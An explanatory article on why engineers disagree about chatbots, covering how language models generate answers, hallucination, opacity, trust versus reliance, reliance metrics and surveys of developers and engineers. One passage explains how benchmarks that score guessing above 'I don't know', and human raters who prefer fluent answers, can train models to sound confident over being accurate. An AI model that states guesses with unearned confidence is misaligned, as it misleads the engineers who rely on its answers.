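# Why engineers disagree about chatbots, and how opacity affects their trust in the answers

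## What do trust, reliance and opacity mean when an engineer uses a chatbot?

A chatbot is a conversational product built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. OpenAI launched the best-known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and engineers in many fields now ask chatbots questions. A software engineer might ask what caused a crash, a civil engineer which clause of a design code covers a retaining wall, and an electrical engineer whether a cable calculation is correct. Some chatbots also work as agents, meaning they run code or edit files as well as reply.

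Engineers disagree about how far to believe a chatbot's answers. Some are enthusiasts, some are sceptics, and most trust a chatbot only under certain conditions. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often the answers are wrong, and partly because they use the same words to mean different things. An engineer who claims to "trust" a chatbot may think well of it, or may only mean that they use what it produces. One who calls it a "black box" may be complaining about a secretive company or about neural networks in general.

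### How a language model produces an answer

When an engineer asks an LLM a question, software splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the numbers through many layers of small arithmetic units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the text affects the processing of the rest. The calculation gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

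The model usually makes this pick partly by chance, which the engineers of these systems call sampling. Suppose someone asks for the tightening torque of a particular bolt, and the model gives "85" a probability of 40%, "90" a probability of 25%, and spreads the rest over other numbers. It can then answer 85 newton-metres in the morning and 90 in the afternoon, with both answers equally well worded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists inconsistent outputs for identical inputs as a known weakness of current systems.

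An algorithm, not a person, sets the model's weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text, and when it mispredicts the next token, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. In post-training, people judge the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check. Many recent models, known as reasoning systems, are trained to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps are also made of tokens, which the model produces in the same way.

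A chatbot's answer can be fluent but wrong. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur in nearly every document, so a model learns them thoroughly, but many facts follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as their example. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

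Kalai and colleagues explain this mathematically by comparing writing a valid answer with the easier task of classifying a given answer as valid or invalid, on a test set that is half valid answers and half random errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier by counting an answer as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that, apart from small correction terms, the model's error rate when writing answers is at least twice its error rate when classifying them. If nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, the model classifies them badly and must therefore also do badly at writing answers, even if the training text contains no mistakes. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The pin layout of an obscure connector,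 or an exception that one manufacturer mentions in one bulletin, is probably more like a birthday than a rule of grammar.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to output "I don't know" in such cases. But most of the benchmarks that developers compete on give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes admits ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also notes that human judges often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their preferences can then reward a model for sounding confident over being accurate.

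None of this makes a fluent answer likely to be wrong. Training on human feedback has reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions, and automatic checks push models towards code that runs and correct sums. But the quality of the prose is no sign that an answer is right, because a chatbot can state a wrong torque as fluently as a right one. Sceptics often dismiss chatbots as mere autocomplete, though writing one token at a time is no particular reason to doubt a given answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that their proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it predicts the next word.

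### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity is the user's inability to see or follow how an input leads to an output. With chatbots it has three sources: the vendor's secrecy, the user's lack of training, and the scale of the computation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outsiders know little about how companies develop, test and safeguard most of the advanced models, although some developers are highly transparent. It acknowledges that companies sometimes need secrecy to protect trade secrets, but adds that this makes independent study harder. A vendor's own developers face this secrecy only with competitors' models. Some vendors reduce it by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, though they may still withhold the training data.

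A chatbot can be opaque to engineers because they lack training in machine learning. A structural engineer may not understand a complete description of the transformer, just as a machine-learning specialist may not understand a seismic design calculation. The people who build the models do not have this difficulty, and users can reduce it by studying. Software engineers can have it too, because a neural network's behaviour is not written in source code that they could read.

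The scale of a model's computation makes it opaque even to its developers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model, Claude, develops strategies for solving problems during training. The billions of computations behind every word encode these strategies, which "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". An engineer with a downloaded model could record every multiplication and still not know why 85 came out ahead of 90.

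An LLM is opaque partly because of its size, but also because it has no written method behind it that an engineer could study. A finite element program, which engineers use to calculate stresses in a structure, also performs more operations than any person could follow, but its programmers started from known equations. An engineer can study those equations and run a textbook case through the program to see whether it gives the expected stress. An engineer who doubts a chatbot's answer has to test the answer itself, because they cannot trace the calculation back to the step that went wrong.

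### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

People used opaque machines long before chatbots, and the standard account of trust in such machines comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the user's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, because trust then guides people in place of understanding.

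Reliance is what the user does, such as pasting a chatbot's function into a program or putting the torque value it gave on a drawing. According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An engineer may trust a chatbot but not use it because explaining the problem would take longer than solving it. Another may distrust it but use its code anyway to meet a deadline. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since someone sure of the answer has little use for advice from any source.

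Even researchers confuse trust with reliance. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise papers that treat a developer's acceptance of generated code as trust, including some with co-authors at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Of the 13 software engineering papers on trust in their literature search, one used an established definition and a related model of trust. In information systems, a neighbouring field, 20 of 24 papers built on established models. Baltes and colleagues also point out that many developers adopt AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. The number of accepted suggestions can therefore rise while trust falls.

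Some philosophers argue that the word "trust" should not be used for software at all, because trusting someone means that they could betray you, and software without consciousness or responsibility cannot betray anybody. Others adapt the concept to machines. Lee and See's definition avoids most of this disagreement because it describes the user's attitude and doesn't require the machine to have motives.

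Trust can be well or badly placed, and Lee and See distinguish three properties that make the difference.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Suppose a chatbot picks the governing load combination for a beam correctly in 70 cases out of 100. A structural engineer who expects 95 overtrusts it, while a colleague who saw it fail once and now expects 20 distrusts it. Overtrust can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

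Resolution is how much trust varies with differences in capability. For example, a chatbot might get 98% of an electrical engineer's unit conversions right but only 50% of her questions about protection relay settings. If she is 80% confident in the conversions and 75% confident in the relay answers, her trust has low resolution, because it differs by only 5 percentage points where the chatbot's accuracy differs by 48. Her average confidence may be about right, but it won't help her decide which answers to check.

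Trust has high functional specificity when an engineer trusts a chatbot's separate functions to different degrees, rather than trusting the product as a whole. For example, a software engineer might let a chatbot write unit tests but read every line it produces on thread locking. Trust can also be specific in time, as when a mechanical engineer is more careful on a day when the chatbot cannot search the standard it normally uses.

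Specificity matters a great deal with chatbots because their abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "jagged" because the same system does well on difficult benchmarks but fails at some basic tasks. A single level of trust, high or low, will therefore be wrong for much of an engineer's work. A person's general inclination to trust is also a poor guide to how well they will judge a machine. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This is only one result about older automation, but it is a reason not to assume that a sceptic catches more errors than an enthusiast.

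Engineers can base their trust in a chatbot on what Lee and See call its performance (its record so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Opacity hides most of the process. Purpose is also a weaker basis for trust than usual, since developers build chatbots for almost any task and seldom for the engineer's particular one. That leaves the record, which is useful only if it covers the task in question. Williams (2026) makes this case for lawyers in *From Process to Evidence*. Under their professional rules, lawyers should verify AI output in proportion to the tool and the task. To do so they would need to know how often a tool fails at that task, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice, and he finds no such body of evidence for legal work. An engineer who has to sign off a calculation needs the same information.

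### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Overreliance is accepting incorrect outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that users may underrely because they believe they can decide without advice or because they consider a machine's advice inferior.

Counting how often people end up agreeing with a chatbot will not measure any of this. Much of the agreement would have happened without it, because user and chatbot had the same answer from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer each question alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice coincide. The rest yield two rates:

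- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the user was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the user adopted the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the user was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

Both should be as close to 100% as possible. In an invented example, an engineer answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The chatbot is right on 60 of those 70 and on 20 of the 30 the engineer got wrong, for a total of 80.

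| Engineer's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Questions | What the engineer does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Adopts 13, rejects 7 | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Resists 6, gives way on 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| | | 100 | | 79 |

The RAIR is 13 out of 20, or 65%, and the RSR is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The final score is 79, 9 points higher than the engineer alone and 1 point lower than the chatbot alone. Perfect reliance would have scored 90, because the engineer, the chatbot or both were right on 90 of the questions. Underreliance lost 7 of the 11 missing points, and overreliance lost the other 4.

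Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person and machine together score higher than either does alone. The engineer who weighed each disagreement scored 79, which fails this strict test because accepting every chatbot answer unread would have scored 80. Two better decisions would have raised the engineer's score to 81 and passed. But in the 10 cases where the engineer was right and the chatbot was wrong, accepting every answer unread loses all the correct answers, while the careful engineer loses 4. If a mistake in one of those cases could bring down a floor, one extra point overall is a poor reason to accept answers unread.

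The example also shows why counting how often an engineer accepts the chatbot's answers is misleading: engineers with the same count can end up with different numbers of correct answers. This engineer switched to the chatbot's answer in 17 of the 30 cases in which only one of the two was right. Another engineer could also switch 17 times and finish with 87 correct answers, by adopting only right ones, or with 67, by adopting all 10 wrong answers and only 7 right ones.

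Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who switched at random would adopt right and wrong advice equally often, and the two rates would add up to about 100%. The engineer's add up to 125%. Random switching at the same frequency would have given a score of about 76, so the engineer's judgement added about three points.

The same sum suggests another reading of one of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They asked people recruited online, not engineers, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice that was right on half of the reviews shown. In the group given advice without explanations, the RAIR was 29.6% and the RSR 71.9%. These rates add up to 101.5%, which suggests that people tended to keep their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Accuracy in that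 group fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. Professionals can do better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6% among 46 physicians, close to the figures in the invented example.

Judging a chatbot's answers case by case helps an engineer only if the errors have a pattern the engineer can learn to recognise, such as a weakness in one type of calculation. If the errors are random and leave no trace, the engineer can't tell which answers are wrong, and the best policy is to always follow whichever is right more often, the chatbot or the engineer's own judgement.

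Both rates come from experiments, and ordinary work rarely supplies the data to calculate them. Few engineers write down their own answer before they ask the chatbot, so there is usually no way to know whether it corrected or misled them. Real outputs are also seldom entirely right or wrong, and an engineer may keep half of a generated function and rewrite the rest. Some errors are omissions. Williams observes that nothing in a legal draft points to an authority it leaves out, and that the only way to find the gap is to redo the work. A list of load cases with one missing poses the same problem, since every line on it may be correct.

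## How divided are engineers about chatbots?

The largest survey of engineers' opinions covers software developers. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs it every year and published the latest results in October 2026. More than 30,000 people in 169 countries took part, and 14,428 of them described their attitude to using AI tools at work: 32% were very favourable, 30% somewhat favourable, 15% neutral, 15% somewhat unfavourable and 7% very unfavourable. "AI tools" includes coding agents as well as chatbots.

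Opinions are spread out, then, though supporters outnumber opponents by almost three to one. Developers agree more closely about trust. Stack Overflow asked how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow, and 14,304 people each picked one answer:

| When developers trust the output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
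| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Four in five developers chose one of the first three answers, all of which attach a condition. While 4,564 developers are very favourable towards AI, only 949 trust it for important decisions. Even if all 949 were very favourable, they would make up about a fifth of that group, so most of the group do not trust AI with important decisions. Another 3,104 developers have an unfavourable attitude, but only 1,754 do not trust AI for most tasks. If nearly the same people answered both questions, at least a third of the unfavourable developers must have chosen an answer that expresses some trust.

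Developers use AI in ways that fit these answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI mainly generate code in areas they already know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake reaches customers.

Some answers to the trust question are about how easy the output is to check and others are about how much is at stake, but respondents could choose only one. A developer who asks a chatbot for small scripts and tests each of them could have picked either "when I can easily verify" or "low-risk tasks only". The 48% therefore probably understates how many developers care about verification.

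### Did trust rise from 31% to 87%?

Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% combines the four answers that begin with "I trust it", including the one limited to low-risk tasks. In 2025, Stack Overflow instead asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust.

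A developer might think chatbots make a lot of mistakes but happily use one for code she can test in a minute. In 2025 she would probably have answered that she somewhat distrusted its accuracy. In 2026 she would have answered that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output. She would then be counted as trusting chatbots instead of distrusting them, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

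The 2026 answers could just as easily be used to show that trust fell. Only 22.9% of developers trust AI for "many tasks", whether or not those include important decisions, which is lower than any overall trust figure reported for 2025. But this comparison would be no fairer than Stack Overflow's own.

The 31% figure is also doubtful. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in AI's accuracy fell from 40% to 29%. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports a fall from 43% to 33%, and Waters (2026) quotes the same 33% from the survey's results site. In Stack Overflow's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 31% is the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024, which rose to 46% in 2025. Stack Overflow may have recalculated the 2025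 trust figure, or someone may have copied the wrong number.

Trust fell by 10 or 11 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, depending on which trust figure is right, and by 2025 more developers distrusted AI's accuracy than trusted it. Part of that drop may also come from wording. In its retrospective on the two surveys, *A look back before we look forward* (2026), Stack Overflow acknowledges that the 2025 question added a neutral option, which redistributed the answers. A neutral option can draw people away from "trust", but it should also draw them away from "distrust", so it does not explain the 15-point rise in distrust.

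The same press release reports a result in a way that doesn't match the question. It says three quarters of users don't trust AI answers, which conflicts with the 46% a few paragraphs earlier. In the company's other write-up, three quarters is the share who would still ask a person for help *when* they don't trust an AI's answer, which even an AI enthusiast could agree with.

Attitude is a safer guide to change over time, because the surveys asked about it in much the same way each year. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the retrospective:

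| Year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| 2025 | 59.7% | 20.4% | 19.9% |
| 2026 | 62.0% | 21.5% | 16.5% |

Attitudes shifted most between 2024 and 2025, when the unfavourable share tripled. They hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so it would be odd if trust had nearly tripled in that same year. The shares of supporters and opponents both grew a little as the undecided share shrank, so developers may be slightly more divided than a year ago.

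However, a difference of two points is too small to draw conclusions from, because Stack Overflow changed other parts of the survey in 2026. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the question on use now covers "AI tools or AI agents" at work instead of AI tools in the development process, and Stack Overflow no longer asks people whether they are developers by profession.

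### Who answers, and how often they use AI

Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and anyone who sees the invitation can take part. Waters points out that this favours the site's most engaged users. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Many respondents visit the site less than before for simple questions, so developers who have moved to chatbots altogether may never see the survey. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its archive of human answers to AI developers as a way to make their products more trustworthy.

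A separate survey suggests that the distrust extends beyond Stack Overflow's respondents. The project behind Solidity, a programming language for blockchain software, surveyed 1,095 of its developers for 2025. It found that 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output, close to Stack Overflow's 46%.

Trust in AI tools also varies widely between countries. Among the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025, it ranged from 56% in India to 22% in Germany, with the United States at 28%. The overall average can therefore change from one year to the next only because the mix of countries changed.

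People who use AI every day view it more favourably than other people do. In 2026, 71% of daily users were favourable, compared with 62% of all respondents. Stack Overflow gives no figure for respondents who weren't daily users, but the gap between the two groups must be wider than nine points because the 62% includes daily users. If daily users made up 60% of respondents, just under half of the other respondents would be favourable. If they made up 73%, as they do among users of coding assistants and agents, about 38% of the others would be.

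Daily users also trust AI more than weekly users do. According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*, 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. In February 2026, the company ran a smaller survey, designed with OpenAI, that asked almost 900 users about learning with AI. Lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier for both groups, named by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users.

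Experienced developers are more sceptical on average. In the February survey, 56% of them used AI at work every day, compared with 68% of developers early in their careers, and The Decoder reports that 20% of experienced developers highly distrusted AI in 2025. Developers who distrust a tool may use it less, so these figures don't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two effects.

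### Engineers outside software

There is much less evidence on mechanical, civil and electrical engineers, and most of it comes from small or loosely described samples. The most detailed recent survey, *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), covers about 400 US engineers and engineering students. It is by Omni Calculator, a company that runs a website of online calculators. The survey's headline figures are that 86% use AI, 6% trust it without hesitation, 71% say it saves time and 9% say it improves accuracy. The report ends with a list of Omni Calculator's own calculators, which the company recommends for the precise mathematics that AI often gets wrong.

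*How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (Buntz, 2026) gives more detail about the survey's method. Omni Calculator ran the survey online in January and February 2026, and respondents identified themselves as engineers or students. The company calls them a targeted sample but does not explain how it found them or how many were students. Only the 347 people who use AI were asked about trust, so the 6% is a share of AI users, not of all engineers. Of these users, 88.8% trust results only with verification, 5.8% trust them without hesitation and 5.5% don't trust them at all.

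The 9% for accuracy looks more damning than it is. Respondents could name up to three benefits of AI, and 9% named accuracy as one of them. Some of the other 91% may well think that AI improves accuracy a little but matters more for something else. The figures for time show how much the form of the question matters: 71% picked time savings as a benefit, yet 93.4% of users told the same survey that AI had saved them time. (Whether people can judge this is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

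Omni Calculator also asked users about their concerns, again allowing up to three choices. They chose accuracy and reliability 295 times, data privacy or security 205 times, ethical or safety risks 184 times, and lack of explainability, the "black box" problem, 100 times. So about 85% of users worry about wrong answers and about 29% about opacity. A gap this wide suggests that most engineers care more about whether an answer is right than about how the model produced it, although some may have left out explainability only because they had used up their three choices. The ways they check answers fit this. When a chatbot gives them a technical result, 52.4% do a quick calculation by hand and 29.4% look in a manual or textbook, while 13.8% trust the result if the reasoning and steps look correct.

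Structural engineers appear to see it differently. In a survey by the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) in the United States, 85% of respondents identified transparency as a key area to address. Almost 30% used AI tools weekly or daily, and 67% were interested in adopting AI if they had the right tools and training. These numbers are rough at best, because NCSEA's announcement gives no sample size, survey date or recruitment method. "Transparency" is also broader than "explainability". Engineers who chose it might want to see how the model works internally, vendors to publish their test results, or colleagues to declare which calculations a chatbot wrote.

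Newer surveys by professional bodies tend to measure use rather than trust. Designing Buildings' *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026) reports a survey by two British bodies, the Federation of Master Builders and the Chartered Institute of Building, for the first half of 2026. It found that 57% of construction businesses were using AI more than they had a year earlier, and 22% were not using it at all. The survey covers firms rather than individual engineers, and use can rise while trust falls, as happened among software developers in 2025.

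Some of the older polls covered opinion in more detail. *The Promise and Peril of AI*, from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), describes a poll that the institution and its magazine ran among readers less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Of the 125 who replied, 61.3% felt positive about the introduction of AI in engineering, but 54.1% were not comfortable with AI making critical decisions in engineering projects. Reduced human oversight was the main concern for 66%, and 69.7% agreed that engineering needs heavy regulation of AI. If the same people answered the questions on attitude and regulation, at least three in ten both felt positive about AI in engineering and wanted it heavily regulated.

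### Enthusiast and sceptic are not two ends of one scale

A survey from the summer of 2023 tests this overlap directly. Murray, Maclachlan and colleagues (2025) ran it from the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow and reported it in *A ‘snapshot’ of engineering practitioners views of ChatGPT*. They invited practising engineers through professional social media networks. They call this random sampling, but the respondents selected themselves. Of the 163 people who started the questionnaire, 86 finished it, and 55 of those had used ChatGPT for work.

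Those 55 users answered further questions, from which the researchers built two scores. The expected-benefit score combines the impact a person thought ChatGPT would have on their work over the next year with the improvements they ticked, such as efficiency, quality and creativity. The apprehension score is the number of concerns they ticked, which included leaks of intellectual property, fewer jobs and misuse of ChatGPT. Users ticked about four concerns on average.

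Engineers can have high hopes for chatbots and still worry about them, so they don't fall on a single line from enthusiast to sceptic. The researchers measured how use, expected benefit and apprehension were related with the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 (one score falls perfectly in step as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise perfectly in step). Frequent users expected more benefit (*r* = 0.65) but were no less apprehensive than occasional users (*r* = 0.02). People who expected more benefit were, if anything, slightly more apprehensive (*r* = 0.21).

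With only 55 people, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.21 runs from about −0.06 to 0.45, which still excludes the strong negative correlation that a single scale would require. The interval around 0.02 runs from about −0.25 to 0.28, so frequent users could be somewhat less apprehensive than other users.

Another reason for caution is that the 31 engineers who had not used ChatGPT at work never saw the questions about concerns, and the firmest sceptics are probably among them. The apprehension score also combines worries that don't necessarily go together, such as job losses and leaks. Its reliability was only about 0.6 out of 1, and noisy scores push correlations towards zero. All these findings concern the ChatGPT of 2023, which was far weaker than today's models.

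Even so, other surveys fit the idea that hope and worry belong on separate scales. The clearest example is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, in which 40% of 1,692 American physicians were equally excited and concerned about AI. A question that runs only from very favourable to very unfavourable has no good option for them. Some would probably tick "neutral", as would colleagues with no interest in the subject. The 15% of developers who chose the middle answer to Stack Overflow's attitude question may therefore include both torn and indifferent people.

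Two engineers can disagree about how useful a chatbot is but share the same fears about it, or agree that it is useful but disagree about the risks. Calling one an enthusiast and the other a sceptic doesn't show whether they disagree about its usefulness or its risks.

Worry doesn't necessarily make people check. Twelve of the 55 users in the Strathclyde survey (22%) had used ChatGPT to do a whole task with no human checking, at a time when it was much less accurate than it is now.

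### What do engineers mean when they say they trust a chatbot?

Researchers, like survey designers, have trouble pinning down the word "trust". In *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 papers on trust in LLMs for software engineering and 70 from the broader literature on trust. They also surveyed 25 practitioners about how they understand trust, what it depends on and how to measure it. They conclude that trust is loosely defined and inconsistently measured, and that research on it does not match what practitioners expect. People often use "trust", "distrust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, although the first two describe a user and the third describes a system. A survey of 25 people can reveal different meanings of trust, but it is too small to show how common each one is among developers.

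Khati and colleagues' own typical example of trust is a developer accepting or rejecting a generated snippet, which is reliance. They also ask whether distrust is just a lack of trust or a separate state. Survey writers have to take a side on this when they choose the answer options. In 2025 Stack Overflow let developers say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI's accuracy, and roughly a fifth to a quarter took neither side. The 2026 question has no neutral option, so such developers had to either choose a condition under which they trust AI or say they reject it for most tasks.

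The surveys in this section measure at least three different things under the same name. Stack Overflow asked engineers in 2025 what they believed about accuracy, and in 2026 what rule they followed for when to use the output. Omni Calculator asked whether they hesitate. An engineer can believe that a chatbot is usually right, use it only for minor tasks, and still hesitate every time.

How a survey defines trust largely determines its headline figure. Omni Calculator announced that only 6% of engineers trust AI without hesitation, while Stack Overflow announced that 87% of developers have some level of trust in it. The answers behind these figures are similar. Omni Calculator would have reported about 95% if it had counted everyone who trusts AI at least with verification, as Stack Overflow did, and Stack Overflow would have reported 7% if it had counted only those who trust AI for important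 decisions.

For the large group in between, "I trust it when I can verify it" may not describe trust. An engineer who checks every result has little uncertainty left, so she barely needs to trust the chatbot. She could say that she doesn't trust it and still work the same way.

Khati and colleagues recommend replacing single questions with fuller measures. It would also help to ask engineers how often they expect a chatbot to be right on a particular task, such as sizing a cable or writing a database query, and then test the chatbot on that task. None of these surveys did this, so they show how many engineers are enthusiastic or sceptical, but not which group judges chatbots' abilities more accurately.

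## Why do engineers with the same chatbot find it useful or useless?

Professionals with the same chatbot and the same task can use it in very different ways. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 18 pairs of software professionals up to 90 minutes to design an app that helps students find bicycle parking on a campus. Every pair could use the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, as much or as little as they liked. Two pairs ignored it. Five used it to look things up, such as how to build Google Maps into the app. Eight had it draft parts of the design, which they then reworked, and three had it write the entire design document.

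Experience in software design did not appear to explain these choices. One non-user doubted that describing the problem to the chatbot would be quicker than solving it. Another distrusted its answers and thought the pair could work out everything in the task themselves.

### Asking for a finished product or for guidance

Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Code Generation*, propose a framework that organises such reasons. They followed 24 software professionals at 10 companies in Europe, among them developers, testers and managers, who used ChatGPT in their ordinary work for five days between March and July 2023. The participants handed over their chat logs and answered a survey at the end. From this material the researchers concluded that three things shape how useful people find a chatbot and how far they trust it:

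- the purpose of the conversation
- internal factors, meaning the user's personality and expectations and the way they write prompts (the requests they type in)
- external factors, such as company policy, legal worries and how up to date the chatbot's knowledge is

Purpose matters because a request for a finished artefact, such as a function or a test plan, can fail differently from a request for guidance. Engineers find out at once if generated code doesn't compile. If the chatbot recommends a poor data structure, they may notice while writing the code, or may build on the advice for weeks. In 62% of the 180 work-related conversations, engineers sought guidance. In 32% they asked ChatGPT to produce or change an artefact, and in the other 6% they used it to learn about a general topic.

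Participants who used ChatGPT to generate artefacts tended to trust it less than those who used it to brainstorm or to modify existing ones. Khojah and colleagues suggest this is because requests for new artefacts often left out necessary context and mistakes in the result are easy to see. Participants who used ChatGPT to learn trusted it a great deal, and none seemed troubled that it gave no sources. Their trust doesn't show that its lessons were better than its code, because the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, only five participants used it to learn, and people new to a subject have trouble noticing a wrong explanation. Trust may have depended more on how easy errors were to see than on how many there were.

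The internal and external factors can reinforce each other. Some newcomers tried ChatGPT on questions they could already answer, expected no mistakes, found some and soon gave up. Sceptics also tended to leave out project details for fear of leaking them, which gave the chatbot less information. One test engineer could not ask for help with analysing requirements because the company did not allow staff to share them, and a rule like that can make even a capable chatbot useless for the task.

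Some of these findings are out of date. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, and it often made up sources when asked for them. The participants who trusted it least complained mainly about the lack of sources, but many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find. The 62% figure is probably out of date too, because agents that can edit files give people more reason to ask for finished work.

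Later interview studies fit the framework, although some use equally old data. Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development*, interviewed 16 early adopters between March and July 2023. The developers got better results on well-defined problems and routine jobs such as unit tests than on complex, novel code. The software professionals in *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025) also used LLMs selectively, and their trust depended on the context and on how critical they thought the task was.

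### Uneven ability

What engineers use a chatbot for also determines which of its abilities they see. The best-known experiment on chatbots' uneven abilities tested management consultants, not engineers. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) worked with the Boston Consulting Group to give 758 people realistic tasks, randomly assigning each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of prompt writing. On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, people with AI completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced better solutions.

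The researchers also gave consultants a business problem chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. According to a summary of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the consultants had to combine evidence from a spreadsheet and interviews to solve it. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer. In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0% and 70.6% did, an average drop of about 19 percentage points.

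Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The size of the drop in performance shows little about typical work, since it comes from one problem chosen so that the model would fail. The model is also old. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026) dates the first version of the paper to September 2023. The more lasting result is that consultants could not easily see where the frontier lay, even in work they knew well. Two engineers who each try a chatbot on one task can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and each can be right about the task they tried.

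There are similar gaps today, even inside a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well the company's coding agents do its own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents finished an estimated 79% of tasks without human help when monitoring models during training, but only 25% when writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. A researcher who mostly hands over monitoring would therefore see the agents succeed far more often than a colleague who hands over serving code. These are OpenAI's own estimates for a product it sells, and an agent that fails to finish a task may still save someone time.

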